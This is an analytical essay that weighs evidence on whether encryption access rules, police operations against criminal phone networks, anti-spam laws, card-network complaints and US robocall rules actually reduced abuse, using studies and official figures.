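The public dispute resumed in 2014, when Apple and Google announced they would encrypt the contents of phones by default. FBI director James Comey said this would let people put themselves beyond the law. He wanted investigators to have a built-in way to read encrypted data when a court allows it, which specialists call exceptional access.

Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists replied in 2015 with a report called "Keys Under Doormats". Several of them, including Diffie and Blaze, had written the 1997 criticism of key recovery. Their most specific objection was that exceptional access would require somebody to keep encryption keys, or an equivalent, that modern messaging systems are designed to destroy. These systems constantly replace their keys so that a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Exceptional access would also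 add machinery to systems that already fail because they are complicated, and whoever held the access keys would become an obvious target for spies and criminals. The specialists also asked which governments would get access, since a company that gave it to the United States would have trouble refusing China.

Real cases support the concern that intruders can exploit built-in access. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly switched on the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about a hundred people, including the prime minister. Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, used a random-number generator suspected of containing a back door in some products, and in 2015 it disclosed that someone had tampered with its code. Outside researchers found that the intruder had changed a value in the generator, in effect taking control of the back door. In 2024, American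 officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into US phone companies, reportedly reaching systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The officials then advised likely targets to use end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read.

Law enforcement agencies reply that a judge may already authorise police to search a suspect's home, car or post. A British government spokesperson said that the online world "is no different" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). British officials have also proposed designs without a master key. In 2018 two technical experts at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ suggested that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's chat. The encryption would stay intact, but the company would be misleading its customer about who was in the conversation,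 and its software would have to make this possible. The experts also argued that criminals who learned of the scheme would not simply switch services.

There is a case for comparing risks instead of demanding perfect safety. Apple holds the keys to most customers' iCloud backups by default, so that it can help people who are locked out. Many companies guard similar keys, usually successfully. Jarvis and Martin say the relevant question for policymakers in the 1990s was probably whether the government would accept an extra weakness in return for what it gained. But a worldwide backdoor into private messages would be a far more attractive target than one company's backups, and a failure would be harder to undo.

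"Keys Under Doormats" mainly argues that exceptional access would harm lawful users. It does not show that such access would have no effect on crime. Many careless suspects use the software that came with their phone, and some of them would be caught. Suspects with more expertise could still install software without a back door, as critics of the Clipper chip had said. Estimating the size of each group requires good figures, and the FBI's have been poor. For some time it said that encryption had kept it out of about 7,800 phones in a single year. In 2018 it admitted a counting error, and The Washington Post reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

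Investigators can also get into encrypted devices without weakening encryption for everyone. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock the phone of a terrorist who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It dropped the case after an outside party got into the phone through a technical flaw. Using such a flaw still puts other people at risk, because the flaw stays open as long as the police keep it secret, but the FBI does not have to create it.

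### The criminal phone networks

Encryption did not always put criminals out of reach, even when they paid heavily for it. From about 2016 several companies sold modified phones that could do little except exchange encrypted messages. EncroChat, the best known in Europe, charged around £1,500 for six months and had about 60,000 users. French and Dutch investigators compromised the network in the spring of 2020 and for more than two months copied messages from the handsets, where the text is readable, so they did not need to break the encryption. EncroChat noticed in June and told its customers to throw their phones away.

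Three years later, Europol, the EU's police agency, reported that police around the world had made 6,558 arrests, seized or frozen almost €900 million, and seized more than 100 tonnes of cocaine. Britain's National Crime Agency said the messages had helped it avert more than 200 threats to life.

Many EncroChat customers moved to a rival, Sky ECC, which had about 170,000 users. Belgian, Dutch and French police were soon reading its messages too. In March 2021 they acted on them, and Belgian officers searched some 200 addresses in one day. Belgian prosecutors credited the operation with the seizure of 17 tonnes of cocaine.

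Some of Sky's customers then switched to ANOM, which the FBI was secretly running with the Australian police. Each ANOM message carried a hidden means for the police to decrypt it, which made the system a form of key escrow. Active users rose from about 3,000 to about 9,000 after Sky collapsed. In June 2021 police in more than a dozen countries announced over 800 arrests, based on some 27 million messages. Clipper had failed partly because few people would knowingly buy a phone with a spare key for the government, and ANOM avoided that problem by deceiving its buyers.

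Defendants challenged these operations, mostly without success. English law keeps messages intercepted in transmission out of criminal trials, so EncroChat defendants argued that the police had intercepted theirs this way. In 2021 the Court of Appeal held that the messages came from the phones' storage and allowed them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that prosecutors could obtain EncroChat material that another member state already held, but that courts must disregard evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to carry great weight. Commenting effectively is difficult when France treats its method as a defence secret. In Australia, Parliament passed a law in 2024 to confirm that the ANOM messages had not been unlawfully intercepted, and the High Court upheld it the following year. The best objection to the operations is still that judges were asked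 to approve searches of everybody on a network, including people whom nobody yet suspected of anything.

Arrests and seizures don't show whether crime fell, because they measure police work, and drug traffickers can replace a lost shipment or a jailed courier. EU countries reported record cocaine seizures in 2023, the seventh record year in a row, which is hard to reconcile with a crippled trade. Europol said in 2024 that its actions had broken up the market and that criminals were turning to smaller or custom-built encrypted services. Police later got into several of these too, including Ghost and Matrix.

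It makes sense that dedicated phone networks repeatedly failed their customers. Each network has its own servers, resellers and software updates, which form a chokepoint, and buying one of its phones puts the user in a group that interests police. A trafficker who uses an ordinary app such as Signal on an ordinary phone is hidden among millions of other people. Police can still hack that phone, recruit an informant or seize the device while it is unlocked, but they have to do so one suspect at a time.

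### Where the disputes stood in December 2026

The British government served Apple with a technical capability notice, which orders a company to keep the ability to help investigators. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that stores the keys to most iCloud data only on the customer's devices. Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users in February 2025. For almost two years the government refused to say whether a notice existed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears some national security cases, confirmed on 19 November 2026 that it did, as Martin reported. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful and should hear the question in the first half of 2027.

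According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the government reportedly withdrew one notice and issued a second that covers only Britain. British customers who already had the iCloud encryption setting will eventually have to turn it off, but it remains available everywhere else. The order was only a partial control, yet Apple responded by removing the setting in Britain, as it might have done under a ban. Nobody has published evidence of how many investigations the change has helped. Although careful criminals can avoid iCloud, journalists and stalking victims who wanted the protection have lost it.

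The European Union is negotiating over scanning messages for images of child sexual abuse. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have covered encrypted messages, which usually means checking files on the phone before it encrypts them (client-side scanning). *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) describes a provisional agreement to leave encrypted content out. It also describes temporary rules that let companies scan unencrypted messages until April 2028, as Google, Meta, Microsoft, LinkedIn and Yubo do.

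That agreement looked less secure by the start of December. The German Bar Association warned that a new proposal from Ireland, which chairs the talks among governments, would drop the explicit protection for encrypted messages, and it fears this would permit voluntary client-side scanning (Reuter 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The European Parliament wants detection limited to particular suspects and approved by a judge (Rudl 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). Nearly 600 scientists signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to a campaigner's account (Breyer 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The talks were due to finish on 8 December, but no agreement was in sight.

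Canada's government has chosen a general law, Bill C-22, which would require electronic service providers to be able to carry out lawful orders for information. Supporters say the present gap in that ability is serious. One speaker in the Commons debate, recorded on openparliament.ca, said some providers had received court orders and were "not unwilling but unable" to obey. Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026) call the bill "long-overdue" in *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part I*. The House of Commons passed it in June after the government cut the debate short.

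The bill's encryption rules are a compromise that neither side likes. A company need not decrypt anything unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key, and it need not create a "systemic vulnerability". Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor and critic of the bill, describes the reactions in *Is Compromise on Encryption Possible?* (2026). Police chiefs say the bill barely improves on existing law. Nearly two dozen technology companies and industry groups say it could still force them to weaken everyone's security, because the definition of a systemic vulnerability leaves out risks that affect only people under a warrant. A Senate committee tightened the definition in November but kept that exclusion (Geist, *Doubling Down on Metadata*, 2026).

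On 3 December Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed one more safeguard, an amendment to prevent anyone from using the second part of the bill to make a provider decrypt information or weaken end-to-end encryption. The Senate rejected it by 49 votes to 13. Senator Tony Dean argued that the amendment would erode a framework police had wanted for more than twenty years, and that it was unnecessary because the bill didn't touch end-to-end encryption. When a colleague asked whether both could be true, he replied, "I obviously believe it can." Geist's *I Obviously Believe It Can* (2026) takes its title from this exchange. The Senate then passed the bill by 58 to 6 and returned it to the Commons with its other amendments. Signal has said it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service.

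The part of the bill that police may end up using most would let the government make providers keep metadata, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where. Encryption usually hides much less of this than of the messages themselves. A senior police officer told senators that it would be a problem if a provider said that collecting such data did not fit its business, and the committee defeated a proposal to limit retention to data that providers already collect. Metadata helps investigators without weakening any encryption, but keeping it also creates a record of the movements and contacts of people who have done nothing wrong.

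### Two verdicts

The inevitability argument cannot be judged for controls on encryption itself. Key escrow was never properly tested, because it was voluntary and the government dropped it. The export limits lasted long enough to test, but nobody measured crime against a baseline. No public figures exist on the effects of the British notice, and the Canadian and European rules are unfinished. The existing evidence is mixed. Determined people obtained strong encryption throughout the 1990s, as the argument predicts. Most other people went without it until companies built it into their products, so a rule aimed at the companies did have some effect. It also left millions of lawful users with weak protection, so reducing crime would not have been enough to justify it.

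There is also no good record of a ban for comparison. The FBI's proposed ban never became law. France came closer than most democracies, requiring official permission for strong encryption until the government relaxed the rules in the late 1990s, but there is no clear measure of how those rules affected crime.

The inevitability argument held in part for the abuse of encryption. Police read the messages of tens of thousands of people who had paid heavily for secrecy, while encryption stayed lawful for everybody else. The 200 threats to life averted in Britain matter more than the tonnes of cocaine seized, because preventing a murder reduces harm even if the drug trade recovers. But each success lasted only until the remaining customers found another service, and trafficking shows no sign of a lasting fall.

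## Did anti-spam laws reduce spam?

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite spam as an abuse that laws have failed to stop. Researchers can check this more easily than how criminals use encryption, because anyone can set up an email address as bait and count the junk that arrives. The counts still confuse people because the amount of spam sent, the amount that reaches inboxes and spam's share of all email can move in different directions. For example, a spammer may send a billion messages, of which filters let through a few thousand.

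### Opting out and opting in

The US Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003, and it took effect on 1 January 2004. The act still lets companies email strangers if they follow a few rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the act, sets out these rules in a guide for businesses. The headers, which show who sent a message and by what route, must be accurate, and the subject line must match the content. The sender must also identify the message as an advert, give a postal address, offer a working way to opt out and honour opt-out requests within ten business days. Each email that breaks the rules can cost the sender up to $53,088, and some practices, such as sending spam through somebody else's computer without permission, can lead to a prison sentence.

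Ordinary recipients cannot sue under the CAN-SPAM Act. The act also overrode stricter state laws, as Ramasastry's *Why the New Federal "CAN Spam" Law Probably Won't Work* (2003) pointed out. California's law, due to take effect the same day, would have banned even truthful advertising email unless the sender already had dealings with the customer. Anti-spam campaigners called the federal law the "You-Can-Spam" Act, according to SCL's *Opening up the CAN-SPAM Act*.

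Canada's anti-spam law, usually known as CASL, took effect on 1 July 2014. It requires companies to get a person's consent before sending any advertising, whereas the American law lets them send it until the person opts out. Businesses that break the Canadian law risk fines of up to C$10 million.

### Who expected the laws to fail

Timothy Muris, who chaired the FTC, gave his view of spam legislation in August 2003, while Congress was still considering it. "No one should expect any new law to make a substantial difference by itself," he said, according to the FTC's account of the speech. Finding a single spammer could take months and a dozen or more subpoenas, and many spammers had too little money for a fine to matter. He was sure that the new do-not-call list would cut telephone sales calls, but he advised people not to waste their time signing up to a similar list for email. Most spam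 was already so plainly crooked, he argued in remarks reported in CBS News' *No-Spam List Panned*, that its senders would ignore new rules as they ignored the old ones. (Muris also had a reason to keep expectations low, since his agency would have to enforce whatever Congress passed.)

Ramasastry, a law professor, agreed and added that American spammers could move offshore. Cloudmark, an email security company, had similar doubts about Canada's law. Its *Canadian Anti Spam Law (CASL)*, published within weeks of the law's start, welcomed the rules but predicted no significant fall in spam, because spamming paid well and prosecution was rare.

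None of these people was making the full inevitability argument. Muris and Ramasastry expected most of the reduction in spam to come from better filters and changes to the design of email, and filters don't make email illegal. They predicted that one kind of partial control would fail and hoped that another would work.

### Measuring the American law

Early findings on spam differed. MessageLabs, an email-filtering company, saw spam rise from 60% of the world's email to 80% during the act's first year. The FTC counted the spam arriving each day and thought it had levelled off. *FTC: CAN-SPAM Is Working* (Mark, 2005) reported that the internet provider America Online (AOL) had told the FTC that its members received 75% less spam in 2004 than in 2003. These findings could all be true, since AOL's members could have seen less spam even as spammers sent more, if AOL's filters caught more of it.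 The FTC admitted that filtering may have done more than the act.

Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, tried to settle the question with better statistics. Kigerl counted, by month, 2,071,965 spam emails that had arrived at bait addresses between February 1998 and December 2008. The analysis used an interrupted time series, which estimates the pattern a series was already following and tests whether it changed when the law began. The monthly counts moved broadly in step with those from the FTC's much larger collection, which suggests that the bait addresses were not unusual.

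Kigerl found no observable effect on the volume of spam, but the result was too imprecise to rule out a large one. The estimate was a fall of about 12%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 55% to a rise of about 70%. The number of messages had grown by around 7% a month on average and varied widely, so only a very large and sudden change would have been detectable. Kigerl also wondered whether spam was too new in 2004 to give a fair baseline.

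Spammers did not comply with the law more often either. The proportion of spam offering an unsubscribe option or a postal address did not change significantly. The proportion with a subject line that matched the message fell about nine percentage points from 81%, but that decline had begun in 2002, and Kigerl's software often classified subject lines differently from a human reader.

Kigerl (2014), in *Evaluation of the CAN SPAM Act*, extended the collection to 5,490,905 emails from March 1998 to November 2013. Kigerl coded news reports of prosecutions, convictions, fines and jail terms by month and checked whether they predicted the amount of spam. As summarised in Kigerl (2015), *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, more trials and more convictions in one month went with less spam in the next. Fines had no effect, perhaps because successful spammers could easily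 afford them. More total days in detention predicted less spam, but more news reports of detentions predicted more spam. Kigerl's explanation in *Deterring Spammers* is that short sentences encourage other spammers by making the punishment look trivial.

The findings on trials are plausible, and Kigerl presents them only as a possible deterrent effect. But they are correlations, and a study with thirteen measures of enforcement will probably turn up one or two by chance. The emboldening effect is harder to believe, because surges of spam may lead to more arrests, which would produce the same pattern.

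Trials may deter spammers, but few trials have been held under the act. The FTC had brought 50 cases against 750 spammers by the end of 2005. Kigerl thought that the agency had too little money to enforce the act and that internet providers, who may also sue, had little financial reason to do so.

Some of the effect may also have been displacement. *Email spam origins* (2016) used the same 5.5 million messages and found that more trials and more press attention predicted less spam linked to the United States. This association was strongest for web addresses registered there. American spammers may have given up, or they may have kept spamming but registered their addresses in other countries.

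One FTC lawsuit may have affected spam sent from Romania. The FTC sued Acquinity, a South Florida company that employed hundreds of people and took in over $100 million a year at its peak, much of it from illegal or exploitative schemes. Soon afterward, the number of Romanian internet addresses sending spam began to fall dramatically, according to Cloudmark (2015), which left open whether this was a coincidence.

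### Canada's 29% and 37%

Cloudmark also published the most quoted figures on the Canadian law. After the law took effect in July 2014, the amount of spam sent from Canada fell by 37%, and Canadians received 29% less email of all kinds. ITBusiness.ca's *CASL reduces spam received by Americans, but not Canadians* (2015) reports that spam made up 16.5% of the email Canadians received before the law and 16.6% after it. The headline reflects the traffic between the two countries, since about 78% of the spam sent from Canada went to the United States and 53% of the spam Canadians received came from there.

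Supporters of the law quoted the two large falls. Michael Geist's *Study Reports Big Drop in Spam Following Canadian Anti-Spam Law Implementation* used them to answer critics who had called the law unenforceable, and the official Mark Schaan cited them to a parliamentary committee, according to openparliament.ca. CIPPIC's *Report Demonstrates Initial Effectiveness of Canadian Spam Reduction Law* (2015) went further and described the 29% as a fall in spam. Critics quoted the flat share, as in Canadian Mags' *Anti-spam rules may have reduced use of email, but not spam* (2015), which relied on an analysis by the lawyer Keith Rose and gave the view of magazine publishers who regarded the law as a burden.

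The figures favour the law's supporters on one point, because they imply that the spam Canadians received fell by nearly 29%, unless the percentages come from different sets of mail. Out of every 100 emails that Canadians received before the law, 16.5 were spam. Afterwards they received 71 emails for every earlier 100, and 16.6% of those, or about 12, were spam. The share stayed flat because other email fell just as fast. CIPPIC's loose wording was therefore roughly right, and ITBusiness.ca's statement that the amount of spam had not significantly changed was probably wrong.

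It is much less clear that the law caused the fall in spam received. Cloudmark compared Canada before and after the law, with no comparison country, at a time when spam was shrinking worldwide. It thought the law had stopped unscrupulous marketers from building mailing lists with easy-to-miss tick boxes, but not professional spammers, who kept advertising bootleg medicines and diet pills. Ken Simpson, who ran the anti-spam company MailChannels, likewise thought the law was reducing "grey area" marketing but would do little about offshore spammers.

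The remaining disagreement is about what counts as abuse. Cloudmark saw the lost marketing email as clutter that people had never properly agreed to receive. Many of the businesses that sent it saw it as ordinary advertising, and the law hurt some of them. A year after the law began, ITBusiness.ca (2015) reported a survey by the email marketing firm Cyberimpact in which 10% of businesses had stopped sending commercial email. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce said that many smaller members had switched to telemarketing, which was more expensive and less effective. The switch also moved some of the nuisance from email to the telephone. But a survey by Constant Contact, another email marketing firm, found that 70% of businesses had changed nothing and only 2% had stopped sending commercial email.

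### Was spam ever 90% of email in 2015?

Canada's industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, makes a bigger claim. On its page *Canada's anti-spam legislation*, it puts spam at 90% of the world's email in 2015 and 45.1% in 2021, and lists the law among the reasons for the fall.

The figure for 2015 is almost certainly wrong. Kaspersky, a security company that publishes a yearly figure, put spam at 55.28% of email that year. *Email Spam Decreases to Less than 50% of all Email*, a web forum post by drmike, quotes another security company, Symantec, as reporting 49.7% for June 2015, the first month below half in over a decade. If Kaspersky was right, spam's share fell by about ten points in six years, not forty-five.

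Kaspersky's series had been falling before then. Professional Security reported that the share was 66.8% in 2014, 2.8 points lower than the year before. It fell by more than eleven points in 2015, the first full year of the Canadian law. But the figure is global, and one country's consent rules can hardly have moved it that far. Kaspersky's *mobile devices become a new target for spam and malware attacks* (2016) attributed the slump to the growth of legal advertising on social networks and coupon services. Nobody has tested that explanation, but it suggests that abuse could fall without any control if a lawful alternative became more attractive.

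ISED reports that Canada was home to seven of the world's top 100 spamming organisations in 2014 and none by 2019. This fits the 37% drop in spam sent from Canada that Cloudmark reported. The ISED count doesn't show whether the seven closed down or moved.

### Filters

A mail provider can screen each incoming message before its customer sees it. Filters check whether the sending computer is on a blacklist, whether the sender's address is forged, and whether the text or links resemble known spam. By 2005 the FTC had concluded that internet providers could block the vast majority of spam.

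Spammers adapted to filters as they did to laws. When mail companies shut down badly configured servers that forwarded anybody's messages and began to blacklist computers that sent spam, spammers moved to botnets, networks of ordinary people's computers infected with hidden software. Ramasastry observed in 2003 that as filters improved, spammers also sent more messages so that some would still get through. The amount of spam sent may therefore rise because filters are working, which makes counts like Kigerl's a poor guide to how much people suffer from spam.

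Spammers need volume because hardly anyone buys. One spam operation that Kigerl described needed 12.5 million messages to find a single buyer. A filter that stops most of the mail can therefore make a campaign unprofitable.

Providers can filter spam without going to court, and filters work against senders in any country, because the provider controls the mailbox. Filters cost money, though, and Muris complained that internet providers and recipients bore most of the costs of spam. There is also little public evidence about how much spam reaches inboxes. AOL reported the 75% figure itself, and Kaspersky's percentages describe email traffic, not inboxes.

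### Three banks

Spam that advertises goods is profitable only if the seller can collect payment. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied which part of that business would be hardest to replace. Over three months in 2010, they collected nearly a billion links from spam, traced the websites behind them and placed more than 100 orders with the shops.

One example that researchers traced shows how scattered the business was. In October 2010 a botnet sent an email advertising Viagra, with a link to a web address registered in Russia. A machine in China directed browsers to the site, another in Brazil served the pages, and a third in Turkey took the customer's card details. The payment went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai in India. The spammers were mostly advertisers who earned a commission, typically 30–50%, from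 the shops they advertised.

The sellers could replace most of these parts almost at once. A new web address cost as little as a dollar, and computers to host a site were plentiful. A new merchant account, which a shop needs to take card payments, took days or weeks to set up, and few banks wanted such customers. Levchenko and colleagues obtained bank records for 76 of their purchases and found that only 13 banks had handled them. Three banks provided payment services for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

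Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeit goods in June 2011. Drug and software companies whose brands spammers were abusing used data from researchers' test purchases to complain to Visa, Krebs on Security (2012) reported. The card networks' contracts already forbade merchants from selling goods that were illegal in the buyer's country. When a company complained, the network warned the merchant's bank and threatened to fine it.

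McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tracked what happened to sellers' bank accounts after complaints. Over two years they made 429 successful purchases from 40 sales networks, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software. In all but a few cases, an account that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The seller could also lose the money the bank was holding back against refunds, often more than $1 million.

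The counterfeit software trade collapsed after one large manufacturer complained about every network's accounts and then about each replacement. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote, "All OEM affiliate programs have closed", where "OEM" was the trade's name for counterfeit software. That was slightly exaggerated, because two networks survived by dropping that manufacturer's products and continuing to sell other brands.

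The drug sellers withstood complaints better. McCoy and colleagues tracked 32 of their accounts that stopped working after complaints. In 25 cases the next successful order went through a different bank, and in only four cases was there no later successful order. That failure rate was no higher than for accounts that nobody had complained about, so the complaints mostly forced drug sellers to switch banks.

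Moving was still costly for sellers, and so were their defences. Some began telephoning customers or demanding photo ID to weed out test buyers, and one spammer said that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Others hid what they sold by mislabelling payments. In 2010 about 90% of drug payments carried the correct business category, but by mid-2012 about 70% were labelled as something else, such as groceries or cosmetics. McCoy (2016) described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

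Ramasastry objected that spammers can move offshore, but acting through banks can still reach them, because a foreign seller who wants American customers has to take their cards. McCoy and colleagues measured sellers' accounts, not the volume of spam, so nobody knows how much spam the complaints prevented. The method also does nothing about messages that make money without a card sale, such as phishing emails, which trick people into giving away their passwords. The FTC warned in 2005 that spammers were increasingly turning to phishing and spyware, neither of which the act covered.

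### Spam that machines write

Spam made up 44.99% of the world's email in 2025, according to Kaspersky (2026), almost the same as the Canadian government's figure of 45.1% for 2021. AI text generators have therefore not visibly raised the share, though they may have made spam worse. Bulk messages were already nearly free to send before AI could write them. AI makes it easy to write a different, believable message for each victim, which used to take a person's time. Kaspersky's analyst Roman Dedenok said that attackers can now adapt tone, language and context to specific targets with minimal effort. Kaspersky, which sells protection against such attacks, gave no estimate of how much spam AI writes.

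If tailored messages found buyers or victims ten times as often, a spammer could make as much money from a tenth of the volume. Spam's share of email would then fall while the harm stayed the same. Kaspersky recorded over 144 million malicious or unwanted email attachments in 2025, 15% more than in 2024, but that figure doesn't show how much AI contributed to the increase.

Well-written spam weakens filters that look for repeated wording, and it removes the clumsy English that once warned readers. Checks for forged sender addresses still work, and spammers who sell fake watches still need a bank to take payments. But attackers are looking for ways around the sender checks. Kaspersky found fraudsters sending messages from genuine OpenAI addresses by abusing the feature that lets OpenAI's customers invite colleagues.

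### The verdict on spam

The inevitability argument held up in part. Canada's law seems to have changed the behaviour of businesses that could be fined but to have had little effect on professional spammers, as expected of a control that stops casual abusers but not determined ones. The American law had even less measurable effect, although it was enforced too weakly to be fully tested. Complaints to the card networks did stop some determined sellers, but mainly in one trade.

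Filters are the best evidence against the inevitability argument, because they leave email lawful and seem to have kept it usable while about half of all traffic was junk. With good long-term figures on how much spam reaches people, they would justify a verdict of "failed" for the argument. Without such figures, that verdict would rest mostly on AOL's account of a single year and email users' everyday experience.

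No country has tried banning email, so anti-spam laws can't be compared with a ban. In 2009 Kigerl doubted that outlawing all spam would have changed much, because most of it was already illegal. By 2015 Kigerl favoured requiring consent, but was confident only that legitimate marketers would obey.

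## Did robocall rules reduce unwanted calls?

The United States has had a consent rule for automated phone calls since 1991, so we can use its record to test Kigerl's doubt that anyone but legitimate marketers would obey one. A robocall is a call that a machine dials or that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Some are welcome, such as school closure notices, but the rules target unwanted ones, which range from sales pitches to fraud.

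### From the caller's duty to the carrier's

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids recorded or artificial-voice calls to mobile phones without the subscriber's consent, except in an emergency. Similar limits apply to home lines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone carriers and enforces the act, requires written consent if the recording advertises something. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2022), Congress had decided that recorded calls were a worse nuisance than live ones and recognised that they were spreading because they cost so little. Unlike the CAN-SPAM Act, this act allows recipients to sue, and they can win $500 or more for each illegal call.

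In 2003 the FTC opened the do-not-call list, which Muris had expected to work. Companies must remove newly listed numbers from their calling lists at least every 31 days. In 2009 the FTC prohibited most recorded sales calls to people who had not agreed to them in writing, whether or not their numbers were on the list. A 2010 law made it illegal to display a false caller ID, known as spoofing, in order to defraud or harm someone.

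These rules did little to stop widespread automated sales and scam calls. *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024) gives an economic reason and a technical one. Robocalling is so profitable that far more operators break the law than agencies can afford to sue. The American phone network also has more than 1,000 carriers, so a call usually crosses several of them, and each passes on little more than the number the caller claims to have.

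In December 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which dealt with both problems. It let the FCC fine robocallers without first warning them and gave the agency four years instead of one to act against deliberate offenders. It also required carriers to authenticate caller IDs. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial under the 1991 act, so callers need consent to use one.

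### What a signed call proves

The authentication system is called STIR/SHAKEN, and the FCC required most carriers that use internet technology to have it running by 30 June 2021. It works like this:

1. The carrier where the call starts checks what it knows about the customer and the number.
2. It writes a short message containing the calling number, the number dialled, the time and a grade for its own confidence.
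3. It signs that message with a secret key, using the same family of mathematics as public-key encryption, and sends it along with the request to set up the call.
4. The carrier at the other end looks up the first carrier's published certificate and checks that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the number on the way.
5. It then connects the call, labels it or blocks it, usually taking other evidence into account as well.

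There are three grades. An A means that the carrier knows the customer and that the customer is entitled to use the number. A B means that the carrier knows the customer but not whether the customer is entitled to use the number. A C means only that the call entered the network through this carrier, which has no relationship with the caller.

Prasad and colleagues compare the signature to a postmark. It identifies the carrier that let the call into the phone network, but it doesn't show who the caller is or whether the caller is honest. A fraudster who rents a real number from a careless carrier can get an A attestation, the highest rating.

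Prasad and colleagues run a honeypot, a large set of unused phone numbers that records incoming calls. About 60% of the unsolicited calls it received in November 2021 carried a caller ID signature, and by May 2024 about 80% did. In 2024 about half of all the calls carried an A, the top grade. Some of those calls were lawful, but a grade given to half of all unsolicited calls is not much use for identifying the illegal ones.

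The signature also disappears when a call crosses older equipment that does not use internet technology. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) calls this the partial deployment problem and describes an industry proposal to send the signed message by a separate route. In the early years, the rushed rollout also caused trouble for lawful callers because carriers could not authenticate many legitimate calls.

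In September 2022 YouMail, which offers a free robocall-blocking app, thought that the STIR/SHAKEN system was reducing the number of campaigns that relied on spoofed numbers. But the remaining scams had become harder to recognise because they now looked like ordinary telemarketing, according to Communications Today. The scammers had adapted, as sellers of fake medicines did when they began to label their card payments as groceries.

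### Tracing calls and cutting off carriers

Investigators find out who made an illegal call through a process called a traceback. The carrier that delivered the call looks up which carrier handed it over, that carrier does the same, and so on until they reach the source. An industry body, the Industry Traceback Group, coordinates the work, and carriers must answer its requests within 24 hours. The group completes a few hundred tracebacks a month, while the United States receives billions of robocalls.

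The FCC also keeps a register of carriers, the Robocall Mitigation Database. Since September 2021, carriers have had to refuse calls that come directly from any carrier not on it. To be listed, a carrier certifies what it is doing to prevent illegal calls, but a listing doesn't mean the FCC has approved those measures. Removal is a serious penalty because it cuts off the carrier's customers, including any innocent ones, from other carriers' customers. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 carriers at once.

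The best evidence on whether this approach works comes from an FTC project called Point of No Entry, which used tracebacks to warn or penalise the gateway carriers that let illegal calls into the country. Prasad and colleagues matched recordings from 31 of these actions against their own honeypot calls. About 99% of the targeted campaigns stopped. The few that continued spread their calls over several carriers, and one, which threatened to cut off people's electricity within 30 minutes, used ten.

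The 99% figure may overstate the project's effect, because Prasad and colleagues define a campaign as a set of calls playing the same recording, so a scammer who recorded a new script would count as having stopped. Many robocall campaigns are also short-lived, and the researchers don't report how many stopped without any action. The project reached only 5.5% of the calls that they could group into campaigns. Enforcement was also slow, with an average of 387 days between a campaign's first call to the honeypot and the first call that investigators traced.

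Blocking individual numbers is quicker but easy to get round, because robocallers change numbers constantly. Prasad and colleagues calculated that a list of numbers compiled from consumer complaints to the FTC could have stopped at most 21% of the calls to one honeypot and 12% of the calls to another. In 2025, YouMail described loan scams that used thousands of numbers and made only a few calls from each (Telecompetitor, 2025).

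### Two counts that disagree

Evidence on whether the rules reduced unwanted calls usually comes from complaints to the FTC and YouMail's estimates of the number of calls. *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (FTC, 2025) reports complaints for each fiscal year (October to September).

| Fiscal year | All complaints | Complaints about robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,008,987 | 3,427,949 |
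| 2022 | 3,054,237 | 1,844,210 |
| 2023 | 2,118,808 | 1,157,748 |
| 2024 | 2,085,410 | 1,099,229 |
| 2025 | 2,618,077 | 1,601,611 |

Complaints fell by 58% between 2021 and 2024, then rose by 26% in a year. YouMail's estimate of all robocalls changed much less. It stayed at around 50 to 55 billion a year, including 52.8 billion in 2024, and was 48.7 billion in the 12 months to July 2026.

One reason for the difference is that YouMail's count includes calls people want. Alerts, reminders and payment notices made up 42% of robocalls in August 2021, according to the YouMail breakdown in MarTech Series' *Just Under 4.1 Billion Robocalls in August Mark 4% Monthly Drop*. YouMail also extrapolates from calls to its app's users, as it explained in *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 4.5 Billion Robocalls in August* (2024). People who install a robocall blocker may well get more robocalls than most.

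Complaints have the opposite weakness. The FTC doesn't verify them, and they cover only the calls people choose to report. Someone who has stopped answering unknown numbers has less reason to complain, even if the calls continue.

If complaints had fallen only because people grew tired of reporting calls, complaints about live callers should have fallen about as fast as complaints about robocalls. Between 2021 and 2025, complaints about live callers fell by 27%, from 1,100,066 to 802,144, while complaints about robocalls fell by 53%. Fatigue therefore probably does not explain the whole decline. Some of the extra fall in robocall complaints could still have come from call centres switching from recordings to live callers.

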